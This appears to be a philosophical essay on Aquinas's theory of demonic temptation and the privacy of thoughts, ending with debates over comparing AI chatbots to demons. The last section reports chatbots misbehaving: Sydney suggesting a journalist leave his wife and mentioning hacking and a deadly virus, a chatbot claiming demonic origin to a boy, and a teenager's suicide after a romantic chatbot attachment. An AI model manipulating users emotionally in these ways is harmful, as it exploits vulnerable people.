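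None of this puts a thought directly into the judge's mind. John of Damascus, an eighth-century theologian, had written that demons put evil into people, while Bede said the devil only kindles wicked thoughts. Aquinas follows Bede and says John must have meant this kindling, since it takes place inside a person. A demon cannot cause a thought, because a person's thinking is subject to his will. It can only make him more inclined to think about something, by persuading him or rousing a passion.

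### Deceived senses and false wonders

Aquinas also says that demons can act on the outer senses. In his example, everything tastes bitter to a sick man because a humour has coated his tongue, and a demon can distort the other senses similarly by moving the humours. It can also put a real object in front of someone, or form a body and appear in it.

In the *Summa Theologica*'s question on the assaults of the demons, Aquinas uses these powers to explain false miracles. A miracle in the strict sense goes beyond the whole order of created nature, so only God can work one. But demons can amaze people who do not know how they do it, much as one man's skill can seem miraculous to another. Some of these wonders are real. Aquinas believes that Pharaoh's magicians produced actual serpents and frogs with the help of demons, since he thought that rotting matter could generate such animals naturally.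 But no natural process can turn a man into a beast or bring a corpse back to life. If a demon seems to have done either, it has only created an appearance by acting on people's imagination and senses or by shaping air into a likeness.

Aquinas adds that a demon can form an image in one man's imagination and present a similar picture to another man's senses. Two witnesses could therefore agree about what they saw and both be wrong.

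Aquinas considers whether a good angel that sends visions is deceiving people. He answers that the angel only shows them likenesses, and if a man takes a likeness for the thing itself, the fault is in his own understanding. In the same way, Christ did not deceive the crowds by telling them parables that he left unexplained. A demon, unlike a good angel, wants the man to make the mistake, but on this account it still produces only the image, and the man makes the mistake himself.

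### How passion affects reason and will

In an earlier question of the *Summa*, on passion as a cause of sin, Aquinas explains in more detail how passion influences judgement. Demons play no part in that discussion, so a reader who does not believe in them can still assess it.

Aquinas holds that a passion cannot move the will directly, because the will seeks what reason presents as good. But it can move the will indirectly, either by distraction or through judgement. The powers of a single soul share a limited attention, so when the judge's desire for the silver becomes intense, he has less attention left for anything else, and his will slackens or stops working altogether. Passion also fixes the imagination on its object, and people cannot easily turn their minds away from it. Their reason then tends to judge in line with the passion, and their will follows their reason. Aquinas compares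 this effect on judgement to the way taste depends on the state of the tongue.

Aquinas holds that many people act against what they know to be right, as experience shows. Socrates had argued that nobody does, and that all wrongdoing is a kind of ignorance. Aquinas thinks Socrates was partly correct, since the will never pursues anything unless it seems good in some way. Following Aristotle, he explains how people act against their knowledge by distinguishing general knowledge from knowledge of a particular case, and what someone knows from what he is considering at the moment. A man may know that fornication is always wrong and fail to consider that what he is about to do is fornication.

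Aquinas, again following Aristotle, describes the reasoning of such a man as a syllogism with four propositions instead of the usual three. Two are general rules. Reason supplies the rule that no fornication is lawful, and passion supplies the rule that pleasure is to be pursued. The man could apply either rule to the act in front of him, but his passion stops him applying the first, so he draws his conclusion from the second. Likewise, the judge could know that judges should not take gifts and still think of the purse only as an easy way to pay for his roof. He might even recite the rule aloud, just as a drunk man, Aquinas says, can utter profound sentences without being able to weigh them.

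Besides distracting and opposing reason, a passion can change the body in a way that hinders reason, as sleep and drink do. Aquinas says that in extreme cases people have lost their reason completely through love or anger.

On this account, a demon could keep the case against the purse out of the judge's mind by strengthening his desire. It does not have to refute the rule against gifts if it can keep him from applying the rule until he has locked the purse away.

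### Without the spirits and humours

Aquinas explains how a demon would produce an image or arouse a passion by relying on the four humours, the vital spirits, and the idea that sinking blood carries sense impressions with it during sleep. Medicine has abandoned all of these, so that part of his account no longer stands as he wrote it. His premise that spirits can move bodies is metaphysical, and medicine has not refuted it, but a reader who sees no reason to believe in such spirits will not accept it.

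The psychological part holds up much better, because it depends mostly on things that people can observe in themselves. Images from the past come back to people without their trying to recall them. Strong feelings involve the body, and drink or illness can change how someone feels. A person in a passion notices whatever is connected with it, finds it hard to think about other things, and judges a particular case differently than he would when calm. None of this requires humours or even a demon, since the litigant could have had much the same effect by leaving the purse open.

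The brain raises a harder problem for the limits Aquinas sets on demons. He can allow a demon to move anything in a man's body and still keep it out of his intellect and will because he holds that those two powers have no bodily organ. But if the brain makes decisions, a spirit able to move any part of the body could interfere with a decision directly, without going through the imagination or the passions. Aquinas would then have to rely on his other reason for saying that only God can move the will from within, which is that God gave the will its inclination towards the good. That reason does not depend on any view of the body, but it will persuade only someone who believes in God.

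### Why a demon cannot compel anyone to sin

Aquinas argues that the devil cannot make someone sin of necessity. It can, however, compel a person to do an act that is a sin in kind, such as killing, unless God restrains it. A person resists temptation only by reason, and a demon can block the use of reason completely by disturbing the imagination and sensitive appetite. Aquinas thinks this happens in people who are possessed. But when a demon has tied someone's reason in this way, nothing that person does counts as his sin. The Latin phrase, in the bilingual text of Aquinas's *The Summa Theologica* (1947), is *ratione sic ligata*, "reason being thus tied".

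Aquinas concludes that the devil can in no way compel a man to sin. If a demon has completely fettered a man's reason and the man kills his brother, he has done something terrible but has not sinned. If the demon has fettered his reason only partly, he can resist to the extent that his reason is still free. Similarly, a furious man who still knows what he is doing sins if he strikes someone, because he could have stopped himself.

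The first half of this answer is true almost by definition. A sin has to be voluntary, so an act that a demon compels cannot be one. A demon that only wanted the brother dead has still succeeded. But the demons Aquinas describes want to ruin people's souls, because they envy the progress human beings can make. If such a demon takes complete control of a man, it cannot make him commit the sin it wanted from him.

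The other half is the psychological claim that reason can resist whenever it is partly free. In his discussion of passion, Aquinas describes two ways to resist. A man can drive the passion away by turning to other thoughts, or he can refuse to act on it while it continues, since his limbs do not carry out the deed unless his reason consents. The judge might think about the litigant's opponent, who had no silver to leave, or he might go on wanting the purse but call the clerk to take it back. Aquinas says that a desire that reason actually resists is not a sin and gives a person a chance to practise virtue. He adds that the devil does not control whether reason resists.

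An objector argues that since an angel can influence the intellect through the imagination, it should also be able to change the will through the sensitive appetite. Aquinas replies that the intellect always needs mental images, but the will can follow the judgement of reason instead of the passion. The judge therefore needs images, which a demon can supply, for all his thinking, but he can decide not to follow a desire that a demon arouses.

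It is still unclear how much a partly fettered man can do. Aquinas allows for degrees of responsibility. A passion that comes before the choice makes the act less voluntary and so lessens the sin. If the passion comes from the choice, as when a man wills revenge so strongly that he becomes angry, it shows how much he wants revenge and does not lessen the sin. Aquinas also says that a sudden movement of passion that leaves no time to deliberate is not a mortal sin (the gravest kind, which turns a person away from God).

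But he gives no test for whether someone's reason is completely or only mostly tied up. The fact that people can resist also doesn't show how often they do. Aquinas says that reason's judgement often follows passion, and the Latin word for "often" here, *plerumque*, can also mean "for the most part". A demon could therefore succeed with nine judges out of ten without compelling any of them.

Fettered reason does not always excuse a person. Aquinas says that a man who deliberately gets drunk is responsible for what he does while drunk, because he willed the cause, and he says the same about someone who willingly entered into a passion that later drove him mad. He does not apply this rule when he discusses the devil, but presumably a man who had nursed a grudge for years and welcomed every angry thought would still be responsible if a demon then inflamed his anger until he could not reason.

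Another difficulty comes from *On Evil*, where Aquinas allows that there can be venial, or lesser, sin in the sensitive appetite. According to *The First Movements of the Sensitive Appetite*, an article on that passage, he says this can happen when the appetite moves without any command from reason and will. If a demon can set the appetite moving before reason can react, it seems able to cause at least a small sin by itself. Aquinas has a possible reply, since he treats whatever the will could have prevented but did not as indirectly voluntary. This reply works if the person could have checked the movement in time, but it is much less convincing when the demon has given him no warning.

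Aquinas also relies on Scripture to show that demons cannot compel people. The First Letter of Peter warns that the devil goes about like a roaring lion, and the Letter of James promises that the devil will flee from anyone who resists. Aquinas argues that neither text would make sense if people had to give in. But he does not think that people resist by their natural powers alone. He considers the objection that God would be unjust to set weak and ignorant people against strong and cunning demons, and answers that God makes up the difference, chiefly through grace and secondarily through guardian angels. Someone who accepts Aquinas's psychology without his theology can still claim that people can resist, but loses much of Aquinas's reason for expecting the contest to be fair.

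### Sins that need no demon

Aquinas denies that every sin comes from a demon's suggestion, and quotes the *Book of Church Dogmas*, which says that some evil thoughts arise from our own free will. He also borrows Origen's argument that even if there were no devil, people would still want food and sex, and would want them in the wrong way when reason failed to keep these desires in order.

Aquinas does call the devil an indirect cause of all sins, because it persuaded the first man to sin and so left the human race prone to sinning. He compares this to drying wood, which helps to cause a fire even though someone else may light it. He adds that every kind of sin sometimes comes from a demon's suggestion, so nobody can tell from the sin alone whether a demon suggested it or the person sinned without any prompting.

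### Temptation as a way of finding out

To tempt, in the older sense of the word, is to test. Aquinas says that the immediate aim of anyone who tempts is therefore knowledge, though he may want it for a further purpose, such as promoting the person he tests or ruining him. The devil's further purpose is always to do harm.

Aquinas gives this explanation in reply to the objection that tempting is a sign of ignorance, whereas demons already know what goes on among human beings. He answers that demons know what people do outwardly, but only God knows the inward condition that makes one person more prone to a particular vice than another. The devil tempts a man in order to explore this condition, so that it can then tempt him to the vice he is most prone to. Cassian describes demons using much the same method.

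The reply does not fit easily with *On Evil*, where Aquinas says that demons can know the habits of a human soul better than they know its thoughts. A habit of greed seems to be the sort of inward condition that makes someone prone to take bribes, so a demon that knows about the habit should not need to test him. Aquinas may have changed his mind between the two works. Or by "inward condition" he may mean something beyond habits and temperament, such as how firmly a person's will is set at the moment. The second reading makes the account of testing easier to defend, because a demon that knew the judge was greedy would still not know whether he was ready to give in.

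Aquinas also thinks that when someone defeats a demon, it most likely leaves that person alone for a time, though it can tempt others. One reason is God's mercy towards human weakness. The other is the demon's own shrewdness, for which he quotes Ambrose, the fourth-century bishop of Milan, who says that the devil is afraid to persist because it shrinks from frequent defeat. The demon may come back later. The Gospel of Luke says that after tempting Christ the devil left him only "for a time".

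### Must a demon see the thoughts it changes?

The *Malleus Maleficarum* includes an objection to the devil's power based on the limits of a demon's knowledge, in *Whether witches can sway the minds of men to love or hatred*. The objection's premise is that everything that acts with design knows its own effect, so the devil would have to see people's thoughts in order to turn their minds to love or hatred.

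The reply uses Aquinas's distinction between knowing a thought in its effects and knowing it in the mind. The devil knows thoughts only in their effects, but that is enough for him to move people to love and hatred "by creating phantasms and darkening the intellect". Demons have also learned which passions people are most subject to from their acts, and use this knowledge to make a strong impression on the imagination.

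This answers the objection only if knowledge from signs is enough for acting deliberately, and ordinary cases suggest that it is. A comedian cannot see into his audience's minds, but he can deliberately make them laugh and tell from the noise whether he has succeeded. Aquinas's account supports a more exact reply. A demon directly produces an image or a passion, and it can know a good deal about these because they are in bodily powers. It does not produce the person's consent, so it need not know beforehand whether he will give it. The objection would succeed against a demon that could change the will itself, but Aquinas denies that any demon can.

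In its reply, the *Malleus* also says that when the bodily changes accompanying a virtuous person's thoughts are too vague for the devil to learn anything certain, the devil troubles that person mainly in dreams. The author means this to comfort the virtuous, but it suggests that a demon can disturb people even when it cannot tell what they are thinking. The author leaves open whether clear bodily signs could give a demon certain knowledge of every detail.

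The *Malleus Maleficarum* goes further than Aquinas on the intellect. It says that the devil can impress a form that prompts an act of understanding, while Aquinas holds that a demon cannot impress intelligible species on the human intellect. The *Malleus* is inconsistent here, since a later passage in the same question says that the devil cannot act directly on the understanding or the will.

One of the author's signs that a man's infatuation comes from witchcraft is that it has so chained his judgement that neither blows, words nor shame can make him give it up. If the chaining is complete and he did nothing to bring it on, then by Aquinas's rule he is not sinning when he goes to his mistress. If it is only partial, he can still resist, and the witch has not forced him. An outsider who sees only that he keeps going back cannot tell which is true.

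## Disputes over why thoughts are hidden from other minds

Aquinas holds that a demon can see the forms by which a person thinks, but not how the person is using them. This limit is hard to reconcile with his view that matter makes things hard to understand. A human mind has to abstract the form of stone from its mental images of stones. An angel has no matter, so its form doesn't need to be abstracted, and the scholastics called such a being actually intelligible. A thought in the human intellect is also immaterial, so it seems that any strong enough intellect, including a demon's, should be able to see it.

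Aquinas raises this difficulty in the *Summa* article on secret thoughts. One objector compares the species in a mind to the shape of a body. Anyone who sees a body sees its shape, so an angel that sees another angel, or a human soul, should also see its species and therefore its thoughts. Another objector argues that the ideas in our intellect resemble an angel more than the images in our imagination do, so an angel that can know the images should certainly know the ideas. Aquinas replies that an angel can see a species without seeing its use. But the use is just as immaterial as the species, so it is still unclear why an angel should see the species and not its use.

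### Kainz's dilemma

Howard Kainz raises the difficulty in a long note in a book on Aquinas's angels. He asks about angels' knowledge of one another, where no human body can be the obstacle. Casey (1989) quotes and answers the note in *Angelic Interiority*.

Aquinas holds that an angel such as Gabriel knows himself immediately, because there is no matter in him to get in the way. God has also given Gabriel an inborn species of another angel, Michael, through which Gabriel knows Michael's "natural being", or what Michael is. But Gabriel cannot know what Michael is thinking unless Michael chooses to reveal it.

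Kainz says this makes an angel's natural being look much like a body. People can see one another's bodies but cannot reliably know one another's thoughts, and Gabriel seems to be in the same position with Michael. If Michael's natural being amounts to a body, it is hard to see how he can be completely transparent to himself. If it does not, it is hard to see why he is not equally transparent to Gabriel, who is just as free of matter. Kainz concludes that the doctrine seems inconsistent either way.

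### Casey's reply

Casey denies that an angel's natural being amounts to a body. Kainz had cited Aquinas's treatise *On Separate Substances* for the idea that this being is "something proportional to a body", but Casey finds no support for it in either of the passages Kainz might have meant. Aquinas wrote the treatise partly against Avicebron, the eleventh-century Jewish philosopher Solomon ibn Gabirol, who thought that angels are composed of matter and form, so it would be odd for Aquinas to give angels a substitute body there. Casey acknowledges that his journal's referee thought one sentence somewhat favoured Kainz's view. In it, Aquinas says that if the matter of spirits is something actual, that matter is their substance. But this is a conditional, and Aquinas uses it to show that talk of matter in angels makes no difference.

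Casey's argument does not depend on that sentence. A human body can hide a mind because matter is not intelligible in itself. An angel's natural being is intelligible in itself, so Michael's natural being cannot hide his thoughts from Gabriel.

Casey still has to explain why Gabriel does not see everything in Michael. He begins with Aquinas's distinction between natural and intentional being. A lion has natural being on the savannah and intentional being in the mind of someone thinking about it. According to Aquinas, God gives Gabriel his own form in both ways, so that Gabriel both exists and understands himself by it. God gives him the forms of other things only as means of knowing them, so Gabriel knows Michael through a likeness.

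This blocks the inference from an angel's knowledge of itself to its knowledge of other angels. What Gabriel can know about Michael depends on what his likeness of Michael represents, and that isn't settled by both angels being immaterial. Casey says the likeness represents Michael's nature but not his operations, such as what he is thinking today. He cites Aquinas's view that being and acting are the same only in God. Kainz uses an article in the disputed questions *On Truth* to show that angels are transparent to themselves, but Casey points out that the same article distinguishes what belongs to an angel through its species from what belongs to it as an individual. Aquinas's example of the latter is the angel's particular operations, which he says another angel could not know merely by knowing the species.

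There is also reason to doubt the general principle behind the difficulty, that an immaterial thing must be open to any sufficiently strong intellect present to it. The human soul is immaterial and could hardly be more present to itself, yet Aquinas thinks it knows itself only through its acts of knowing other things. Duns Scotus, in *Ordinatio*, uses a similar example in an opening argument against the view that an angel knows itself through its own essence. *The Principles of Angelic Self-Knowledge. From Thomas Aquinas to João Poinsot* covers attempts by later scholastics, among them Cajetan and Vázquez, to explain how an angel's intellect and substance interact to produce its self-knowledge.

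Casey then treats matter and will as separate obstacles. A woman who says nothing at a family dinner has two kinds of privacy. Her body conceals her thoughts, though a blush may give one away, and her will has not directed them to anyone. Even when she decides to speak, she must use words or gestures, which may express her thoughts badly. Angels have no body to conceal or reveal their thoughts, but those thoughts stay private until they will to share them. In Casey's terms, having a body is sufficient but not necessary for a mind to be private.

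### Does the reply work?

Casey answers Kainz's charge of inconsistency. An angel can know its own thoughts but not those of other angels if it knows itself directly and knows the others through likenesses that don't include their thoughts. It is harder to explain why the likenesses leave those thoughts out.

To answer this, Casey returns to Aquinas's claim that an angel's inborn forms represent only things in nature, while the motion of the will has no natural cause. He says the argument is valid and depends crucially on the claim about the will, which he defends by saying that a will that depended on natural causes would not be free.

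This defence is incomplete because freedom concerns how a choice comes about, not whether anyone can observe it afterwards. A guest at the dinner may be free to stay or leave, but once she gets up, everyone can see that she is leaving. Aquinas says that demons know what people do outwardly, and much of that is freely chosen. Casey therefore needs a further reason why free acts inside the mind are hidden.

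Casey tries to supply one by comparing thoughts with future events. On Aquinas's account, an angel cannot know next year's harvest through its inborn species because the harvest does not yet have a nature for the species to match. But Michael's present thought already exists, and Aquinas allows that an angel can come to know an event once it occurs, so the comparison does not explain why the thought is hidden. Casey could reply that an act of will never becomes part of nature, even when it is present. Aquinas believes this, but it is the claim that the comparison was meant to support.

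Casey's last argument, a theological one, is that an angel with natural knowledge of other minds and of the future would have to cause what it knew, as only God does, and the gap between Creator and creature would disappear. According to Goris (2012), in *Angelic knowledge in Aquinas and Bonaventure*, Aquinas and Bonaventure both thought that any account of angelic knowledge must maintain this gap. That explains why they would want thoughts to be hidden from angels, but the argument is weaker as a proof that thoughts are hidden, because Aquinas's angels know stones without having made any. God gave them likenesses of stones, and he could presumably have given them likenesses of thoughts.

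If God could have given Gabriel a natural likeness of another angel's free acts, Gabriel's ignorance of them would depend on what God chose to give him. Casey comes close to this view when writing in the summary that God makes an angel's operations known to others only as far as that angel wants. To show that thoughts are hidden by nature, Casey would have to show that no angel could have a natural likeness of a free act, not only that angels lack one. Aquinas's argument supports this stronger claim only if acts of will fall outside the natural order.

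### Opening a thought to another angel

In Aquinas's account of angelic speech, an angel must will his thought to be known before another angel can learn it. As Casey explains, a form can be in an intellect in three ways. Michael may know something without thinking about it, he may be thinking about it, or he may be thinking about it in a way that relates it to Gabriel. Aquinas compares the last two to the difference between a thing that is bright and one that also lights up other things. An act of will moves the form from each state to the next. Michael speaks by willing that Gabriel know his thought, and he needs no sound or gesture to do it.

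Michael can also choose who hears him. According to the Catholic Treasury Network's summary, Aquinas reasons that perfect communication between minds includes private conversation, and that angels must be capable of it because even humans are. Demons have the same ability. The *Summa*'s question on *The Speech Of The Angels* says that angels can speak to each other by nature and that bad angels still do.

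On this account, a thought is private from the start, and Michael has to act only if he wants to share it. This helps make sense of Aquinas's statement in the *Summa* that the will shuts up its secrets. If the will had to hide each thought by a separate act, an unbidden thought might be open to others until the person noticed it. If thoughts are private from the start, an unbidden thought is as private as any other.

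Giles of Rome, who wrote at length about angelic speech in the late 1280s, accepted Aquinas's view that nobody else can see an act of will, but he found a problem with Aquinas's definition of speech. If Michael directs a thought to Gabriel, that is an act of will, so Gabriel should not be able to see it. The definition therefore does not explain how the thought reaches him. Giles concluded that even angels need signs to make their thoughts known.

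Aquinas has the beginnings of a reply. He says that an angel can rouse another's mind to attention by some intelligible power, as a sound rouses the ear. If Michael's willing has an effect in Gabriel, Gabriel can notice the effect without seeing into Michael's will. But an effect that lets one angel learn what another is thinking is much like a sign. Casey reports that Aquinas accepted that angels have signs in a loose sense, in which a sign is anything that, once known, leads to knowledge of something else. So Aquinas and Giles may have disagreed less than Giles supposed.

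Even if sharing a thought is an act of will, others might be able to see the thought without that act. People often tell their friends things the friends had already worked out. Someone could therefore agree with Aquinas that speech is voluntary and still think that one angel can see another's thoughts without being told.

### Duns Scotus

John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan theologian who died in 1308, seems to have held something like this. *Fala e comunicação em João Duns Escoto* (Paiva, 2016) examines his account of angelic speech in the *Ordinatio*, a commentary on the standard theological textbook of the time. For Scotus, speech between intellectual beings is the free sharing of concepts. The speaker must already be thinking of something and must then will to cause the same thought in the listener, who receives it passively. Angels do this without words or other agreed signs.

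In a passage that Paiva prints in Latin, Scotus distinguishes hearing from other ways of knowing. Leaving aside what an angel sees in God, he lists four ways it can understand something. It can see the thing directly, see it in the intellect of another angel that knows it, or think of it through a stored species. The fourth way, in which another angel expresses the thing to it, is the only one that counts as hearing.

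In the other three cases, Scotus says, it makes no difference whether the object is a thinking being. So when Gabriel sees something in Michael's intellect, Gabriel's own intellect produces the act of seeing, and Michael contributes to it as an object, not as a speaker. Scotus does not mention Michael's consent, which suggests that one angel could read another's knowledge without permission. This is not proof, because Scotus is defining hearing here and may have set conditions on this kind of sight elsewhere.

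*Angelic Nature And Knowledge*, a chapter that defends Aquinas against Scotus, is more definite. It says Scotus thought that angels can naturally know the secrets of the human heart with certainty, but that God refuses this knowledge to demons. The chapter cites no text of Scotus for this, and its author is plainly hostile to him, so the report calls for some caution.

Suarez-Nani's *Lire la pensée comme dans un livre* seems to contradict the chapter, but it discusses communication between spirits, while the chapter discusses human hearts. The study reports that Scotus criticised the earlier theologian Henry of Ghent and developed an account of communication that aims to protect each subject's secrets and keep language private. Such an account can keep a conversation private by letting the speaker choose the listener, without showing that unexpressed thoughts are naturally invisible. Scotus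 may also have thought that God protects such thoughts by withholding the help another spirit would need to see them. That would reconcile the two reports, though this explanation appears in neither.

The best-supported conclusion is that Scotus made speech depend on the speaker's will. He probably also thought that one created mind could naturally see some of what is in another, and that God prevents demons from using this ability on people, though the evidence for this last point is the weakest.

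The Thomist chapter also reports that Aquinas and Scotus differed over how angels get their ideas, which may help explain the disagreement. Aquinas's angels know things only through forms that God has put in them, so if no form represents Michael's thought, Gabriel has no natural way of knowing it. Scotus held that an angel can also receive ideas from the objects it meets. If those objects include thoughts, Michael's thought could itself produce a likeness in Gabriel, who would not need an inborn one. Something else would then have to stop Gabriel from seeing the thought, and God's refusal is an obvious candidate.

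The dispute continued long after Scotus. Roling, whose history of angelic language covers fifteen hundred years, describes it as a leading interest of Jesuit philosophers. According to *Angelic Nature And Knowledge*, Francisco Suárez, one of the best known of them, agreed with Aquinas that an angel's ideas are inborn and with Scotus that an angel can reason from one thing to another. He also thought that an angel can be mistaken about the features of what it knows. These views don't commit him to an answer about hidden thoughts, since an angel's inborn ideas might or might not include ideas of what people are thinking.

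### Hidden by nature or by decree

If Aquinas is right that thoughts are hidden because they are acts of will, a demon could not see them however powerful its intellect. Greater intelligence would only make it better at inferring thoughts from their effects. The Thomist chapter makes the same distinction when it says that an angel cannot be mistaken in what it knows naturally, but can be mistaken when it tries to work out the secrets of someone's heart.

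Aquinas holds that no creature can know another's thoughts by its own natural power, though God can reveal a thought to an angel. This protection is very strong, but it depends on the disputed claim that choices have no natural causes.

If God's decree hides thoughts, they are readable in principle. On the view the Thomist chapter attributes to Scotus, a guardian angel could read a man's thoughts while an equally intelligent demon beside him could not, because God had refused the demon that knowledge. If God stopped refusing, the demon could read the man's mind without becoming any more intelligent.

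Even then, the demon could not put thoughts directly into the man's intellect. Paiva shows that, for Scotus, nothing outside a living person can cause a thought in his intellect without first causing an image in his imagination. So an angel has to speak to a human being through the imagination, although it can speak to another angel directly. A demon that could read a man's thoughts would know which images to try, and would no longer have to guess from his face whether they had worked.

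The two answers also differ in how much of each a person who does not believe in God can accept. If only God's decree hides thoughts, then without God a strong enough observer might be able to see them directly. A non-believer can keep a little more of Aquinas's answer, but only if they still place choices outside the natural order. Those who think choices happen in the brain have to ask instead what physical traces a thought leaves and how much of the thought anyone can recover from them.

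## Arguments for and against comparing AI with Aquinas's demons

Writers who bring angels and demons into discussions of AI make three different claims, which are easy to confuse. Some say that AI resembles a demon in how it knows and influences people, others that demons use AI, and still others that AI is too unlike any intellect for the comparison to be informative. Someone can accept either of the first two claims without the other. A demon could use AI without AI resembling a demon, just as it could use a telephone. And someone who does not believe in demons can still think that a chatbot influences its users much as Aquinas says demons influence people.

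Most of these writers have in mind chatbots that run on large language models. These models are programs that learn from an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next, so they can answer questions fluently.

### Do demons use AI?

In *Are Demons Using AI?* (Patheos, December 2024), the American theologian Anthony Costello argues that demons may be using AI. He starts with chatbot conversations that unsettled people. In 2023 the journalist Kevin Roose spent two hours talking with a Microsoft chatbot that used the name Sydney. When Roose asked about its "shadow side", its answers mentioned hacking computers and engineering a deadly virus. Later messages declared love for him and suggested that he leave his wife. Costello also retells a story from John Daniel Davidson's book *Pagan America* about a thirteen-year-old boy who was trying out a chatbot that imitates celebrities. Its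 messages claimed that its father was a fallen angel, that it was thousands of years old, and that it talked to people through AI because it had no body. They then included questions about the boy himself.

Costello also considers the ordinary explanation that a program trained on so much human writing has taken in the worst of it, which questions like Roose's may have drawn out. He allows that this may be the more logical account, but he thinks a Christian should not rule out spirits. In Matthew's Gospel, Jesus sends demons into a herd of pigs, and Costello asks why a spirit that can act through a pig could not act through a machine. He adds that early Christian writers such as Justin Martyr and Minucius Felix considered idols lifeless but still believed that demons used them to attract worship and disturb people's minds.

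The comparison with idols is the best part of Costello's case because it does not require AI to be alive or intelligent. A demon could use a chatbot as it once used a statue. But speech from a statue would need a special explanation, while chatbots answer everyone, and one that has learned from sermons and horror stories can imitate a demon as easily as it imitates other characters. Aquinas says that nobody can tell from a sin alone whether a demon suggested it, and nobody can tell from a chatbot's words alone either. Costello reaches no firm conclusion about demons. He also discusses a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after a romantic attachment to a chatbot, and says that AI can lure people away from reality whether or not a spirit is at work in it.

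Driscoll (2026) is calmer in *The Artificial Intelligence Demon*. He is a Catholic priest writing for Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends Catholic teaching. He says that asking whether AI is demonic is like asking whether electricity is, because both are physical processes, though AI is far more complex. He believes that demons can move physical objects, so he admits that one could use AI to lead somebody astray. But he thinks God's providence limits what demons do, since people very rarely see harm that only a demon could explain. He sees no reason why God would relax those limits because of a new technology.

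This argument works better for physical interference than for temptation. A demon that crashed cars or spoke through chatbots every day might leave evidence, but a suggestion that feels like one's own idea leaves none, and Aquinas thought that demons tempt people fairly often. Driscoll also argues that AI gives demons nothing they lacked before, and this point does apply to temptation. Aquinas's account supports it, because a demon that can stir up images in a person's imagination has little need of a chatbot.

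Catholic World Report's *What place does AI have in ministry or the lay apostolate?* also denies that AI is inherently evil or a tool of the devil, but accepts that people already abuse it. On this evidence, a believer can consider demonic use of AI possible but cannot identify a case of it. A non-believer can set aside the claim of demonic use, because the comparison between how demons and AI systems work does not depend on it.

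### Is AI too unlike an intellect?

The oldest of these comparisons is between computers and angels in general. In *Certain Angelic Characteristics of Computers* (1993), Kainz listed five likenesses, half in jest, to explain why some of his colleagues could not leave their computers alone. Computers and angels are both very fast, communicate almost instantly over any distance, and have vast stores of information. Both can also do many things at once, as an angel contemplates God while it guards a city. Finally, newer software can do whatever older software did, just as a higher angel can do whatever a lower one can.

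*Artificial Intelligence and Thomistic Angelology: A Rejoinder* argues that nothing can bridge the gap between computers and Aquinas's angels, because angels know intuitively. A human being has to work through a proof to learn whether a triangle's angles add up to two right angles, while an angel sees the answer simply by understanding what a triangle is. On this view, Kainz's point about speed misses what is special about angels, which is that they don't reason at all. Even a faster computer still works step by step. The paper recommends that people instead rise in the order of knowledge through the gifts of the Holy Spirit, which give them a share in intuitive knowing after a long spiritual purification.

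Haselager (2024), in *From Angels to Artificial Agents?*, finds a different gap, between smartness (the ability to solve problems and find patterns) and understanding what the problems are about. In 2020 he told a chatbot called Kuki that he no longer played the guitar because he had lost control over his fingers. Kuki suggested looking on a hand, as the best place to find fingers. He says that no human, however distracted, would give that answer, and that it shows the program works by linking words that often occur together. He expected such mistakes to become rarer but did not think this would change the mechanism. He claims that progress in smartness has so far brought no progress in understanding, but not that machines can never understand anything.

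The Kuki exchange is several chatbot generations old, so it is weak evidence about what current systems can do. Haselager's argument depends on whether a system that works by prediction could understand anything even if it stopped making such mistakes. Someone might reply that a program that keeps answering new questions correctly must understand something about their subject, whatever its mechanism. Haselager would answer that correct performance is smartness, which he distinguishes from understanding.

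Haselager thinks the comparison is useful despite the differences. He follows Aquinas, who compared humans with angels partly to show what is peculiar about human thought. Aquinas says that reasoning is to understanding as movement is to rest, so people reason because they do not yet have the understanding that an angel already has. In a parallel comparison of humans with AI, Haselager suggests that AI can go through the motions of reasoning without arriving at understanding, which may lead people to value smartness less and empathy more.

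The philosopher Dhananjay Jagannathan reached a similar view while teaching an undergraduate seminar on angels and demons. In his first essay, *On angels, demons, and artificial intelligence* (2024), reprinted in the online journal Public Discourse, he says he was already sceptical about AI but worried that he was prejudiced in favour of creatures like himself. He could check this by considering angels, which have no bodies, so a theory of intelligence that includes them cannot favour creatures with bodies. If AI fails to meet even that theory's standard, the reason is not that it lacks a body.

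Jagannathan takes from Aquinas two kinds of freedom that belong to any mind. A mind can use its intellect to grasp what things are, not only what strikes its senses, and its will to direct its own thinking and set its own goals. Jagannathan argues that language models have neither freedom, because they rearrange people's descriptions of the world without trying to understand it and have no purposes of their own. He compares their output to an echo in a cave, which is not the rocks speaking.

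He does find one likeness between angels and chatbots. Aquinas held that angels only produce sounds resembling speech when they address people, because real speech needs a living body. Gabriel's greeting to Mary therefore imitated human talk, as a chatbot's letter does, but Gabriel understood what he was conveying.

These are good reasons not to treat AI as a small-scale angel or demon, but they count for less against a comparison limited to how a demon learns what people are thinking. An angel knows natures by intuition, but not secret thoughts. A demon's knowledge therefore differs most from an AI's computation when it concerns natures, which the demon doesn't have to guess at. To work out what a man intends, the demon also has to reason from evidence.

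### Demons and the vulnerable imagination

Jagannathan said little about demons in his first essay, and some readers asked why. He took up the subject in September 2025 in *Demonic possession and artificial intelligence*. He does not find a world full of demons plausible, and he still calls AI a "faux-intelligence". He is interested in the real weaknesses in human thinking that demons are supposed to exploit.

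Jagannathan describes how Aquinas's angels and demons can either shape matter into something that everyone present can see or work on one person's imagination to produce a private vision. Like the sixteenth-century mystic Teresa of Ávila, he finds the private vision more disturbing. A man who acts on a false vision has chosen what to do, but the act is only partly his own because somebody else has tampered with what he believed when he chose.

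Jagannathan sees something like this in life with digital technology. People depend on their senses and on one another for knowledge, and they build their view of the world piece by piece. Smartphones draw their attention away from their surroundings, and machine-made text crowds the search results they rely on. He says the resulting loss of agency can be understood by analogy with demonic possession, though no hostile mind is possessing anyone. He ends by allowing that one might call all this demonic "in a poetical mood".

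Jagannathan accepts that AI and demons harm people in similar ways, but denies that an AI system is like a demon's mind. Temptation would serve his purpose better than possession, in which a demon completely binds a person's reason. Someone who reads worthless search results or talks to a chatbot all evening can usually still stop. Jagannathan describes AI drawing people's attention away and supplying false beliefs, which is close to what Aquinas says a tempter does to a person whose reason is partly free.

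### Vatican texts on AI and manipulation

The Vatican has published several texts on AI since the start of 2025. According to Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et nova*, a note on how artificial intelligence relates to human intelligence, with Pope Francis's approval. Much of the note concerns what AI implies about human nature, though the press paid more attention to its call for regulation.

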